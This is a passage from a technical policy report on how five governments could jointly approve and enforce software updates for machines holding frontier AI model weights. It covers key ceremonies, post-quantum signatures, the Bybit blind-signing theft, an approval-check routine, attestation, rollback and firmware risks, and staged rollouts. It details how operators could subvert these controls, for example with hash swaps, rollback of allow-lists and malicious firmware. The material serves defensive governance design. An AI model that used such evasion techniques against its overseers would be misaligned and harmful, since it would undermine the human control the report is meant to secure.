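A thief can copy a private key from an ordinary computer without leaving a trace. Organisations therefore keep important keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs documents internally and is built not to release the key. The most useful international precedent is the key at the top of the internet's naming system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Computers start from this key when they check signatures on these translations.

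IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the rules for the root zone key-signing key, which IANA manages for ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the naming system. Three of seven "crypto officers" must be in the room for as long as the module holding the key is active. The officers come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate that operates the key, or Verisign, the company that signs the daily records. IANA splits the code that protects the key's backups among a different group of seven people, and five of them are needed to rebuild the key. Each of the seven must prove once a year that they still have their share.

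Under the earlier assumptions, an attacker would control three of seven officers 0.38 per cent of the time, over a hundred times more often than it would control four of five governments. Fewer than three officers would be available only 0.02 per cent of the time. IANA can favour availability in this way because the officers' cards are useless without the module, which sits in a guarded building. The policy even publishes the cards' PIN, 11223344, and it allows the key to sign only one kind of record.

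IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists 58 numbered ceremonies from June 2010 to July 2025, usually four a year, at sites in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. IANA also publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs (*DNSSEC Information*). These records partly substitute for named signatures, because the signature itself does not show which officers were present.

The five members could copy most of this procedure, but not its use of two sites in the United States run by one organisation. The officers can refuse to switch the module on, but they have no signing keys of their own. In the joint system, each member would keep its own module on its own territory and invite the others to watch it generate the key. Witnesses can check that the module is sealed and that nobody exports a copy during the ceremony, but not what happens after they leave. The members should also avoid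 relying on one make of module. IANA's policy has covered two makes since March 2024.

IANA must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which is far too slow for an urgent patch. The members could keep their root keys under this procedure, since they would rarely use them, and keep their release keys in a guarded office where officials can reach them within hours.

In April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, IANA held one ceremony to sign for three quarters instead of the usual one, and it did so again in February 2021. Its policy normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead, but after a disaster it allows the operator to prepare later ones and lock them away until they are due. The members could not sign releases in advance, because the programs would not exist yet. They could sign an extension of the current version in case travel became impossible, but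 that document would be useful to a member that wanted to keep an old version running, so no site should be able to get hold of it alone.

### Post-quantum signatures

A hardware module protects a private key from theft, but a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one. Nobody has built such a machine. An attacker who had one could calculate all five keys, so a quorum would not help. FROST would fail too, since it depends on the same mathematics, as Connolly and colleagues point out.

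Forging a signature requires a quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so the members do not have to worry that someone will exploit today's signatures later. Long-lived hardware is a concern, however, because a machine built in 2027 with the members' public keys fixed in its start-up code may still be using those keys in the late 2030s.

The American standards agency NIST approved two hash-based signature schemes, LMS and XMSS, in 2020. In August 2024 it published standards for ML-DSA, which relies on lattice problems, and SLH-DSA, which is also hash-based. The National Security Agency allows LMS, XMSS and the strongest form of ML-DSA for signing software and firmware on American national security systems, and wants only these used after 2030. The sizes below are in bytes.

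| Scheme | Public key | One signature | Four signatures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 256 | A quantum computer would break it |
| LMS, 1,024 signatures per key | 56 | 1,452 | 5,808 | The signer must never use the same one-time key twice |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 18,508 | Its mathematics has had less scrutiny than hashing |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-256s | 64 | 29,792 | 119,168 | Signatures are large and slow to make |

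LMS suits a release key well. At one release a month, 1,024 signatures last 85 years, and the security of LMS depends only on the hash function, which the system already relies on everywhere else. The drawback is that the signing module must keep track of which one-time keys it has used. If it loses track and reuses one, an attacker may be able to forge a signature. NIST's rules therefore require LMS private keys to stay inside hardware that cannot export them. This also rules out ordinary backups, so a member would need a second module with separate one-time keys.

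Threshold signatures are harder to make post-quantum. An ML-DSA signer makes a random attempt, then discards it and tries again if the result would leak information about the key. Several signers would have to do this together without showing each other the failed attempts. The secret numbers also have to stay small, and multipliers like FROST's make them large. Several teams published protocols in 2025 that make ordinary ML-DSA signatures for small groups, and NIST has invited submissions of threshold schemes for evaluation. A finished standard is probably years away. A multi-signature needs no new protocol, because each member signs with the standard algorithm and the machine counts the valid signatures.

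The members could ask each signer for both an LMS and an ML-DSA signature, and count the approval only if both are valid. A flaw in one algorithm would then not be enough to forge an approval. Four approvals would take about 24 kilobytes.

Choosing the right algorithm at the start is much easier than changing it later. The internet's root key is still a 2,048-bit RSA key, which a quantum computer could break. ICANN first asked for public comment on changing the algorithm in its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), more than fifteen years after the first root key ceremony.

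### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), which blames North Korean hackers. The money was in a wallet that paid out only if at least three of Bybit's authorised signers approved. The theft succeeded even though the keys were good and three signers approved. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstruct how this happened in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*.

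1. Bybit managed the wallet through a website run by another company, Safe. On 4 February, hackers broke into the laptop of a Safe developer, who had probably been tricked into downloading a booby-trapped project. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that they took over the developer's active sessions to get past the login checks, and that the altered code was on the website from 19 to 21 February.

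2. The altered code worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When one of them went to approve a routine transfer, it set the real transaction aside and sent a different one to the signing device.

3. After the signer approved, the code put the real transaction back, now with a signature that belonged to the false one. The other signers therefore probably saw the routine transfer on the website too.

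4. Once the hackers had three signatures, they submitted the false transaction themselves. The wallet's program checked the signatures, found them valid and carried it out.

The false transaction looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it changed the wallet's record of which program controlled it to point to the hackers' program. Bybit's signers had in effect approved a software update that removed the quorum, and the hackers then emptied the wallet.

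The signers could have noticed, because a signing device with the right features would have shown the altered fields, including a number that had changed from 0 to 1 to permit this kind of operation. But the rest was a long string of code that few people can read, and Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had approved a similar operation for legitimate reasons in January. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says the signers approved without checking the full details on the device, a habit known as blind signing.

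The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that investigators found no break-in at Bybit itself. This should worry the five members more than a careless signer would, because each signer may have had a secure computer and key, but all of them relied on the same website to tell them what they were signing. In an earlier theft from Radiant Capital, hackers had to break into several developers' devices, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. The signers were again shown a false display, and checking the website or simulating the transaction did not reveal it.

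### Recomputing the hash

Suppose the members collect their approvals through a portal that A runs, and there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker controls it. The attacker can display the manifest for version 5 but send the signing devices the hash of something else. If the members sign what the portal sends them, a bad update passes about 1 per cent of the time. With independent members and a quorum of four, the probability was 0.003 per cent, so the portal makes a bad update more than 300 times as likely to pass.

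The attack works because one source supplies both the text a person reads and the hash the device signs. Each member can instead compute the hash from its own materials.

1. D's engineers fetch the proposed source code, read it and compile it on D's own computers.

2. They fill in their own copy of the manifest from these results, using a program that D controls. All the members must use exactly the same format, because one extra space would change the hash.

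3. A computer with no network connection computes the hash of D's manifest.

4. The signing device receives the proposed manifest in full, computes its hash and shows it on its own screen. It also shows the main facts in plain words, such as the version number, the quorum and any change to the list of signers.

5. Two officials compare the two hashes, and D signs only if all 64 characters match.

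Officials in a hurry will be tempted to compare only the first four and last four characters of the hashes. An attacker can get past this check by making harmless-looking changes to the bad version until those eight characters match. This takes about 4.3 billion attempts, which a single graphics card can make within minutes. D could have a scanner compare the full hashes, as long as D's own staff supply the scanner.

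An attacker now has to deceive the separate equipment of four governments. The figure returns to 0.003 per cent if that equipment comes from independent suppliers.

The members can also use the same hash to detect an attack. After A signs, B can check A's signature against the hash B has already computed independently. If the signature does not match, A has signed something else, and B can warn the others before the attacker gets a second signature. Bybit's second signer could in principle have found this mismatch, because the first signature did not fit the transaction shown on the website. Safe's server did not check for it either, though Rivas and colleagues found that Safe has since added such a check.

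The signing devices should also refuse to sign anything but a manifest in the agreed format. Bybit's wallet could carry out almost any operation. Rivas and colleagues argue that a wallet limited to transfers could have shown the signers a readable message and might have prevented the theft. Connolly and colleagues likewise recommend that signers check each message, so that nobody can use them to sign arbitrary messages.

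An attacker who cannot fake the hash may try to get the officials to skip the check, for example by announcing that a serious flaw is being exploited and that the patch needs signatures within the hour. The check takes about as long as a build, and any member could suspend copying while it runs.

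## Making the machines reject unapproved software

Once four members have signed version 5, the machines must enforce that decision with no official present. Each machine runs an approval check before it installs a release, and the key service checks each machine before it sends out the decryption key. Neither check can detect a problem that its program does not test for.

### The approval check, line by line

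Petrie and Aarne's sample routine takes the new firmware file, a list of signatures with the signers' names, a table of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k, which is four here.

1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the file, so changing one byte makes every signature invalid.
2. It starts with an empty set of valid signers and goes through the signatures one at a time.
3. It skips a signature if the name beside it is not in the table.
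4. It skips a signature if the name is already in the set, so A cannot sign four times and count as four members. A name enters the set only after a valid signature, so nobody can use up B's vote with a false one.
5. It checks the signature against the public key in the table and, if it is valid, adds the name to the set.
6. It accepts the file as soon as the set has four names, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

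The routine checks that four authorised signers signed this file. It is only a sketch and doesn't cover old versions or expiry, which Petrie and Aarne discuss separately. If the members used it alone, the operator of A's site could exploit its gaps.

| What the routine does not check | What A's operator could do |
|---|---|
| Version number | Reinstall version 3, which still has four valid signatures, to regain a flaw that version 5 fixed |
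| Dates | Install version 5 before the others have finished inspecting it, or after it has expired |
| Intended machines | Install a test version that four members signed for a laboratory, with debugging tools that can display the memory |
| Files other than the firmware | Run the approved program with a settings file that nobody approved |

It also counts names rather than keys. If the table listed A's public key under two names, A would have two votes.

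The release manifest already contains the missing facts, so the members can sign it and make each machine test the entries. This version of the check is for releases that need four votes.

```python
def may_install(manifest, files, approvals, builds, state, now):
    digest = sha256(manifest)

    # Count the members who both compiled this release and approved it.
    count = 0
    for member, key in state.members.items():
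        if (verify(key, b"approve release" + digest, approvals.get(member))
                and verify(key, b"attest build" + digest, builds.get(member))):
            count += 1
    if count < state.quorum:
        return False

    m = parse(manifest)
    if m.system != state.system or state.hardware not in m.measurements:
        return False                      # made for other machines
    if m.version < state.highest_version:
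        return False                      # an older release
    if not (m.installable_from <= now < m.expires):
        return False                      # too early or too late

    # Every program, settings file and policy file must match the manifest.
    if set(files) != set(m.hashes):
        return False
    return all(sha256(files[name]) == m.hashes[name] for name in files)
```

The two labels stop anyone from passing off D's build attestation as D's approval. The function counts signatures before it parses the manifest, so a malformed file from an outsider never reaches the parser. It reads the member list and the quorum from `state`, which is in protected memory, and never from the files under review. Whoever changes that list must make sure no key appears in it twice.

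The machine must also load exactly the bytes it has checked. If it hashes a file on disk and reads the file again later, the operator can swap the file in between. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, describe a service that runs a private add-on to a public language model on Intel's protected hardware. Their program closes this gap by using the bytes it verified instead of reading the file again.

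### What the allow-list has to cover

A's operator can avoid the approval check by starting a machine with different software. But that machine will have the wrong measurement, so the key service will not send it the key.

Li and colleagues built a small version of this arrangement, in which the owner of the add-on releases its decryption key only after checking the attestation report. In their tests, the system rejected altered applications and altered start-up settings before the owner released any secret. The service gave the same answers as the unwrapped model in all 400 test dialogues and took about 1 per cent longer. Both ran inside the protected area, so that figure excludes any slowdown from the protection itself. The tests also used an ordinary processor, not the AI chips that a frontier model needs.

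*Kettle* (2026), which describes a system for building software on protected hardware, explains that the measurement covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel and start-up options, the disk image and the application. A verifier therefore keeps an allow-list of measurements, each with a software version, a hardware type and any required firmware level. If the five sites used two types of processor, every release would add at least two measurements. Each member can calculate these values from its own build.

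A measurement can also cover less than the members assume. According to Microsoft's *Code Upgrade*, a CCF service whose application is written in JavaScript can change the application without going through the procedure for upgrading measured code. The members must still approve the change by vote, but the measurement stays the same. If the ban on retraining were in such a script, an attestation report would look the same with and without it. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) avoids this by listing a tag for the program's file system beside its measurement. A policy board must approve the new values before the new version can start.

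The key service needs updates too, but a new version has a different measurement from the old one, which holds the key. *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (2018) describes programs that hand a key only to exact copies of themselves. To allow upgrades, the first version contains a fixed exception that gives the key to a different program if enough people approve, including some senior to the usual administrator. The paper concedes that this undermines the premise that no human can retrieve the key. The five members would need to include the same exception, with four approvals required, in the first key service they install.

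### Microsoft's upgrade sequence

Microsoft illustrates a CCF upgrade with a service that runs on three machines, or nodes, numbered 0 to 2.

1. The members vote to add the new version's measurement to the trusted list.
2. Operators start nodes 3, 4 and 5 with the new version. According to Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations*, each new node stays "pending" until the members vote to trust it, and they identify it by the hash of its own public key. The service now has six nodes and can survive the loss of two.
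3. The operators retire nodes 0, 1 and 2 in turn. Node 1 was the primary, the node that puts changes in order, so the others elect a new one. For a few seconds the service cannot accept changes, but it still answers queries.
4. The operators shut down the old nodes and delete their records.
5. The members remove the old measurement from the list.

The old version comes off the list last because the new one may fail. If it does, the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025) recommends removing the new version, so that only the old one remains valid.

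Between steps 1 and 5, a machine running either version can get the key. Suppose version 4 has a flaw that lets an operator secretly copy the weights, and version 5 fixes it. A can upgrade 199 of its 200 machines, start the last one with version 4 and still receive the key. The fix does not protect the weights until the members remove version 4 from the list.

Removing the old measurement only stops the key service from sending out the key again. A machine already running version 4 still has the key in memory, so the old nodes have to be retired first. CCF's members can order a new encryption key when nodes leave, and the service uses it for later records. Similarly, if the key for the weights has leaked, replacing it would protect later versions of the model, but A could still use the old key on any encrypted copy it had kept.

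If removing version 4 needed a separate vote, two members who benefited from the flaw could block the removal and keep version 4 on the list until it expired. The manifest for version 5 should therefore state when version 4 leaves the list, so that the same four signatures approve the new version and remove the old one. If the date is too early, sites that have not finished upgrading will lose the key when their machines restart.

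Members can vote blindly on the list, just as they can sign blindly. A CCF ballot is a small program that reads the proposal and returns yes or no, and one of the samples in Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* accepts any proposal. Microsoft also supplies a template that accepts a proposal only if every field matches what the member expects. A proposal can specify the service it is meant for, which prevents anyone from reusing it in another service with some of the same members.

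### Reinstalling old software and restoring old lists

Many chips prevent rollback with a counter in protected memory that can only go up. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) requires the computers in cars to reject every earlier version once a new one is installed. It also requires that only one version is active after an update, whether the update succeeds or fails. Microsoft's sequence is looser because it runs both versions side by side to keep the service available. For the key service, where one flawed copy can leak everything, the stricter rule is better. The paper's design needs about 750 more lines of trusted code and interrupts a small program for about 10 milliseconds. An interruption of even a few minutes would be acceptable for the key service, since machines that already have the key keep running.

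An operator can also roll back data. Suppose the key service keeps its allow-list encrypted on disk. A copies the disk before the members remove version 4 from the list, then restores the copy after the removal and restarts the service. The program is genuine and its measurement is correct, but its list includes version 4 again. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes protected hardware for services that relay queries to language models, warns that any program that saves encrypted data has to defend against this.

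The members could run a copy of the key service at each of the five sites and treat a change to the list as made only when four copies have stored it. A restarted copy would ask the others for their lists and use the newest. At most one of the others can have missed the change, so answers from two of them are enough. This works as long as only one operator at a time restores an old disk.

### How long an operating licence should last

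A machine that already has the key and never restarts could run version 4 indefinitely, regardless of the allow-list. Petrie and Aarne point out that voluntary updates are enough if the aim is only to prove which rules a machine followed, because its report lists them. The members want every machine to follow the new rules, so they need the operating licences described earlier, each with an end date and a minimum version. When the licence expires or the minimum rises above the machine's version, the enforcement software deletes the key from memory and stops. The machine should also store the highest minimum version it has received and reject any licence with a lower one.

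The table assumes that each machine gets a new licence when half of the current one has passed.

| Licence length | Longest time a site can keep version 4 after the members retire it | Renewals per machine each year | Shortest delivery failure that could stop a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 8 | 45 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 24 | 15 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 104 | 3.5 days |
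| 1 day | 1 day | 730 | 12 hours |

The machines can receive frequent licence renewals without being exposed to the internet. Petrie and Aarne suggest using data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, so that licences can come in and nothing can go out. Signing the licences is harder. Officials can meet in a guarded office to sign a licence every two weeks, but not twice a day, so daily licences would need automatic signing, with keys as exposed as TUF's timestamp keys.

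Frequent attestation is easier than frequent licence renewal because it doesn't need an official's signature. *Verifiable Computation with Trusted Execution Environments and On-Chain Digital Rights Tokens* (Kruger and Georg, 2026) recommends attesting each machine at every restart and once a day, because certificates expire and chip makers publish new warnings. The members could combine daily attestation with a 30-day licence. Licences mainly work against a site that puts off updating, since no licence is short enough to stop a thief who can copy the weights in 15 minutes.

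### Publishing a release before it runs

CHAINIAC's public log can expose a secret build made for a single site, such as one that sends E's queries to an attacker. *Papaya* (2021), a system for training models on data that stays on users' devices, also uses a log. It adds each program to the log before releasing it, and the devices take part only if the program is there. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, remains. In a log of 1,024 releases, ten hashes are enough for a machine to recompute the root and confirm that a particular release is included. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the root.

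An update must not be able to replace the program that checks the log. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (2022) points out that nobody can rely on new code to report its own installation, because the code may be malicious. In the paper's design, a small fixed program on protected hardware sends users the hash of an update before running it, and keeps a list of past hashes that the developer cannot erase.

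It also matters who runs the log. In *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), the service provider signs the software but a separate non-profit runs the log. Microsoft's Signing Transparency, now a finished product, logs signatures for four of the company's own security services. The security firm IOActive reviewed it between April and June 2025 and concluded it met its commitments. But Microsoft both signs the software and runs the log, and five governments would each want their own copy of the log.

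Microsoft describes the benefit as "detection over prevention", so the members would still need the inspection period described earlier. Each machine would have to store the length of that period, such as two weeks, in its protected memory, because an attacker with four signatures could write today's date in the manifest's "installable from" field. Urgent repairs would also have to wait, unless the members set a shorter period for them, which an attacker would then try to use.

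### Which code ran, and whether it should have

Kruger and Georg write that the hardware proves which code ran, and "governance decides whether that code should have run". In their system, people pool private data and let others run only listed programs on it. A public ledger holds the hash of each listed program, and the hardware will not run a program whose hash does not match one of these.

The weak point is the list of permitted programs. Whoever creates a pool chooses the list, and contributors decide whether to join. Kruger and Georg acknowledge that someone could persuade contributors to join a pool with a malicious program on its list. The hardware would then run that program as written and issue an accurate report about it. Their prototype ran only simple calculations on small data sets, so it shows that the parts work together but not that they would work at scale.

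A vote by four of the five members protects better than one creator's choice if the voters have checked the program themselves. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild the programs that run on protected hardware, notes that rebuilding them takes more time and skill than most end users have, though a few experts can publish values for everyone else. D and E would need their own experts to check the program.

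*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) requires a vote to admit, reconfigure or expel a machine. A set number of the group must approve, based on attestation reports and the chip makers' lists of revoked hardware. This prevents a single administrator from adding a compromised machine. But it also gives chip makers power over membership, because a maker that revokes a type of chip can get every machine of that type expelled.

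### Firmware that no member votes on

Chip makers have a more serious power than blocking an update. Every protected processor runs its maker's firmware, which guards the memory, computes the measurement and signs the report. *They don't care about this* describes the usual assumption that the processor and its firmware are trustworthy. If a maker alone can sign that firmware and can get a new version onto a machine, it could read the weights, so the quorum for reading them is one under the weakest-path rule.

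Such firmware could copy the memory while reporting version 5's correct measurement. A chip maker may not need a real machine to produce false reports. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), Microsoft's guide to AMD's protected hardware, explains that the keys that sign attestation reports belong to AMD's own hierarchy of keys. Whoever controls the top of that hierarchy could certify a key that belongs to no chip and use it to sign false reports on an ordinary computer. A maker can also stop machines. According to the same guide, a CCF node outside Microsoft's cloud fetches AMD's certificates from a server such as AMD's when it starts. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware could make existing AI chips stop unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically authorises them.

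No processor maker is publicly known to have signed such firmware for a government, but there is a precedent in cryptographic equipment. For decades, American and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, and read many of its customers' messages. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies, so if A were the United States, it could compel one of them to sign the firmware, then install it at its own site without help from any other member.

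Today's controls on firmware mainly protect against out-of-date versions. According to the IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), AMD derives each chip's signing key from a secret in the chip and the patch levels of its firmware, so a machine with old firmware cannot sign as if it had the new version. Earlier AMD chips just reported their own version number, as enclaive's *TCB versioning* explains. Intel lets the owner of a secret decide whether to trust a machine with out-of-date firmware. Li and colleagues faced this choice because the cloud they used reported its status as "OutOfDate". Their strict policy would have withheld the key, so they wrote an exception for the experiment.

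These rules usually set a minimum version, which does not protect against the maker, who would give malicious firmware a higher number. The members should instead list the exact firmware versions they accept and vote on each new one. They would then sometimes have to run firmware with a known flaw while they examined the patch. Microsoft's cloud has a similar gap one layer up. A new CCF node there can present a signed measurement of its supporting software from an issuer the service already trusts, so the members may be trusting the issuer rather than a particular version. CCF also lets members vote on exact measurements.

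The members have several ways to narrow the gap that remains.

- They can register every machine's chip when they install it, as CCF's members vote on each node, and send the key only to chips on that list. Invented chips would then get nothing, but bad firmware on a real chip still could.

- They can require chip makers to publish the hash of all firmware in a log. Microsoft says its log can hold firmware signatures and points to Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that verifies firmware. A log would expose a special build for one site only if the chip reported its firmware truthfully.

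- They can split the decryption key among key services on chips from different makers. If each of three makers had a 1 per cent chance of cooperating with an attacker, and any two shares were enough to rebuild the key, the attacker would succeed 0.03 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues' prototype ran on chips from Intel and the Chinese company Hygon. But this protects only the stored key. A machine that runs the model has the weights in its memory, so if the sites used all three makers' chips for that, any one maker would be enough and the risk would rise to about 3 per cent. Xu and colleagues can also compute on split data without reassembling it, with less than 18 per cent overhead, but the comparison is with other methods of that kind, which are far too slow for a frontier model.

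- They can commission a chip with open firmware that accepts updates only from k of n members. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 to 40 person-years to design such a processor. If chip makers built it into their own products, it would take roughly four to eight years to replace the existing chips in frontier work. Whoever manufactured it would still need watching.

Until such a chip exists, the members can control how firmware gets onto the machines. They could keep every machine off the internet and let new firmware in only when inspectors from two other members are present to compare its hash with the approved one. At A's site, this would work only as long as A let the inspectors stay.

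## Installing an update in stages

An update can have four valid signatures and matching builds and still contain an honest mistake. If all 1,000 machines installed version 5 on the same day, the mistake would affect every member at once, and the members might need days to agree on a repair. To limit the harm from such mistakes, software companies usually install a new version on a few machines first and wait to see whether anything breaks.

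### A schedule for version 5

Suppose, for illustration, that four members sign version 5 on 1 March 2027. The working machines may install it from 15 March, so the members can test it during the two weeks of inspection.

| Stage | Dates and minimum wait | Machines on version 5 | Passes if | Stops if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test machines with dummy weights | 1–14 March, 14 days | 50, outside the 1,000 | Every request in an agreed test set gets the right answer, including requests the machine should refuse | An answer differs from version 4's and no approved change explains it |
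| Two machines at every site | 15–21 March, 7 days | 10 | Each machine restarts, gets the key and passes the test set every day | One wrong approval or one unexplained crash |
| Twenty machines at every site | 22–28 March, 7 days | 100 | The machines pass the same tests while doing ordinary work | One wrong approval or three unexplained crashes |
| Whole sites, one after another | 29 March–12 April, 3 days each | 280, rising to 1,000 | The site carries its normal load for three days | One wrong approval, or the site loses 5 per cent of its machines |
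| The new rules start everywhere | 19 April, noon UTC | 1,000 | Every machine has attested to version 5 | A member's pause is in force |

The manifest lists a stage for every registered chip, which the members assign by lot. The key service sends no key to a version 5 machine whose stage has not opened, so A's operator cannot switch to version 5 before the others. A stage opens when four of the five copies of the key service confirm that the previous stage has passed, that the waiting time is over and that they hold no order to pause.

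### How much a quiet week proves

Suppose version 5 has a fault that strikes a machine once in 200 days on average. The probability that a machine avoids the fault on any given day is 0.995, so the chance of seeing it at least once in N machine-days is 1 − 0.995^N. Ten machines running for seven days make 70 machine-days, which gives the members about a 30 per cent chance of seeing the fault. To reach 95 per cent, they need about 600 machine-days, or 100 machines for six days.

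| Stage | Machine-days | Chance of seeing a fault that strikes once in 200 machine-days | Once in 10,000 machine-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two machines at every site | 70 | 30% | 0.7% |
| Twenty machines at every site | 700 | 97% | 7% |
| Whole sites | 9,600 | Almost 100% | 62% |

The rarer fault would strike the full system about every ten days, but it would probably go undetected until whole sites were running version 5. As a rule of thumb, after N machine-days without an incident, the members can be 95 per cent confident that a fault strikes less than three times every N machine-days. If the two smaller stages, which total 770 machine-days, passed without an incident, the members could rule out only faults more frequent than about one in 260 machine-days.

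These figures assume that engineers recognise the fault the first time they see it. If it looks like an ordinary crash, they have to judge by the number of crashes. Suppose version 4 crashes once in 1,000 machine-days. A hundred machines would then have three or more crashes in a week 3 per cent of the time, so three is a reasonable limit. With the one-in-200 fault added, they would reach that limit 79 per cent of the time, down from 97 per cent when engineers recognise the fault on sight.

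The calculation also assumes that the fault occurs at random. Many faults instead depend on stored data or on how many machines already have the update, and adding identical machines does little to reveal them.

### What the Internet Computer's rollouts missed

The Internet Computer, a blockchain network that runs applications, already combines a vote with a staged installation. According to Internet Computer Wiki's *Replica Upgrades*, token holders first vote to "elect" a new version, and then vote on installing it on each subnet, a group of machines that hold identical copies of the same data. The network aims to keep its subnets on the same version, but Internet Computer's *Releases* says that each can run a different one. DFINITY, the foundation that develops the software, prepares a release on Thursday and submits it to the vote on Friday, to give voters time to review it. The subnet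 votes need less deliberation. DFINITY's *Setting Up Neuron Following for Subnet Upgrades* describes an arrangement in which an automated system and at least one member of the release team must approve each subnet's upgrade.

Separate votes make a staged update easy to stop, because the next upgrade doesn't happen unless someone proposes it. They would suit five governments less well, since each vote under the 4-of-5 rule has an 8 per cent chance of failing for lack of signatures. The chance that at least one of four further votes fails is 29 per cent. It is better for the members to sign the whole schedule with the release and give each one a right to pause it.

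The network's failures show that installing an update in stages can miss problems with stored data. In March 2024, most subnets took a new version without trouble, but two crashed when they restarted. DFINITY's *Post Mortem* (2024) attributes the crashes to old error codes in the subnets' stored records, which the new version could not read. Two months later, another subnet stopped for more than two and a half hours because of old data that the software should have deleted. DFINITY's *Post Mortem* (2024) on that failure says that the tests could not have caught it because they do not use the live network's data.

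Test machines with dummy weights have the same limitation. The members therefore need a stage with real weights and real records, and it should include a few machines at every site because each site has its own records and users.

In December 2025 the Internet Computer upgraded the 20 machines through which users reach it, one at a time over a day. The new version could not accept connections. After each upgrade the automation waited for any alerts about that machine to clear, but no alert covered this fault. Users were unaffected at first because the machines still running the old version took over the work. Once the last machine was upgraded, nobody could reach the network for almost half an hour. DFINITY's *Post Mortem* (2025) lists new alerts and tests that try to connect. DFINITY was also considering upgrading one or two machines first and waiting 24 hours before upgrading the rest.

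Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates for websites, describes a similar failure in *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* (2025). Its engineers gradually upgraded a group of machines that look up internet addresses. The upgrade script set each machine to pass its queries to another in the group, and the service failed completely only when they upgraded the last one.

In both cases the fault stayed hidden while any old machines were still running. The 50 test machines should therefore include a complete small system, with its own key service, in which nothing runs version 4. The schedule also requires each machine to answer test requests correctly, because the absence of alarms is not enough to show that the update works.

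### Data that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike, a security company, released its Windows program in stages. The program, which watches computers for signs of attack, went first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the program also reads data files that describe new kinds of attack, and CrowdStrike sent these to all connected customers at once. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers that received it between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

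CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a feature released in February that expected 21 input values, when the program supplied only 20. The test files and the first four files for customers accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. A file sent in July did check that field, and the program read memory past the end of its inputs. The tool that checked files before release missed the error because it was also set up for 21 inputs. Ten days after the July release, about 99 per cent of the Windows programs were online again. CrowdStrike has since sent out its data files in stages too, with a waiting period after each stage, and lets customers choose when to take them.

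Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic for other companies, had two outages of this kind within three weeks. On 18 November 2025 its engineers were gradually changing access permissions in a database. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that the change put duplicate entries into a file used for detecting bots. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it over the software's limit of 200, and the software failed. Cloudflare refreshed this file every few minutes and sent it to its whole network, so the staged database change had an immediate worldwide effect. Because only part of the database had changed, some of the files were good, and the network recovered and failed again several times, which led staff to suspect an attack at first. Traffic was largely back to normal after about three hours.

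On 5 December, Cloudflare was rushing to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used web framework. It was installing the main change in stages when engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it. They switched the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had been in the code for years, and for 25 minutes it took down sites that account for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Cloudflare (2025) notes that staff followed the standard procedure for switching off a rule, but had never used it on the type of rule that ran the tool.

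Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) admits that the company had not applied its staged process to configuration changes. Cloudflare says that by spring 2026 most of its internal configuration changes went out gradually and were reversed automatically if something broke. Google had the same weakness in June 2025. According to its incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), policy data with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and, in every region, crashed the program that checked it.

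In each of these cases, data or configuration bypassed the stages that the company applied, or would have applied, to code. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had good reason to want speed, because attackers change their methods quickly. The five members will have similar reasons, so they should decide in advance what may skip the stages. Settings files, new rules and lists of signers should all go through every stage, even though a settings file may need only three signatures. Only orders that stop something, such as a suspension of copying, should be exempt.

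An urgent repair could go through the same stages with shorter waits, but these would be unlikely to catch a rare fault. Ten machines running for one day would reveal the one-in-200 fault only 5 per cent of the time.

The members should be careful about copying Cloudflare's rule for unreadable configuration files. Cloudflare's software now keeps using the last good configuration and, if it has none, may let traffic through unchecked. A website can reasonably prefer unchecked traffic to an outage, but a machine without a readable policy must not decrypt the weights. Keeping the previous policy is also risky, because A's operator could deliberately damage the new file to stay under the old rules. A machine should therefore use the previous policy only until its licence expires.

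### Why a planted back door passes every stage

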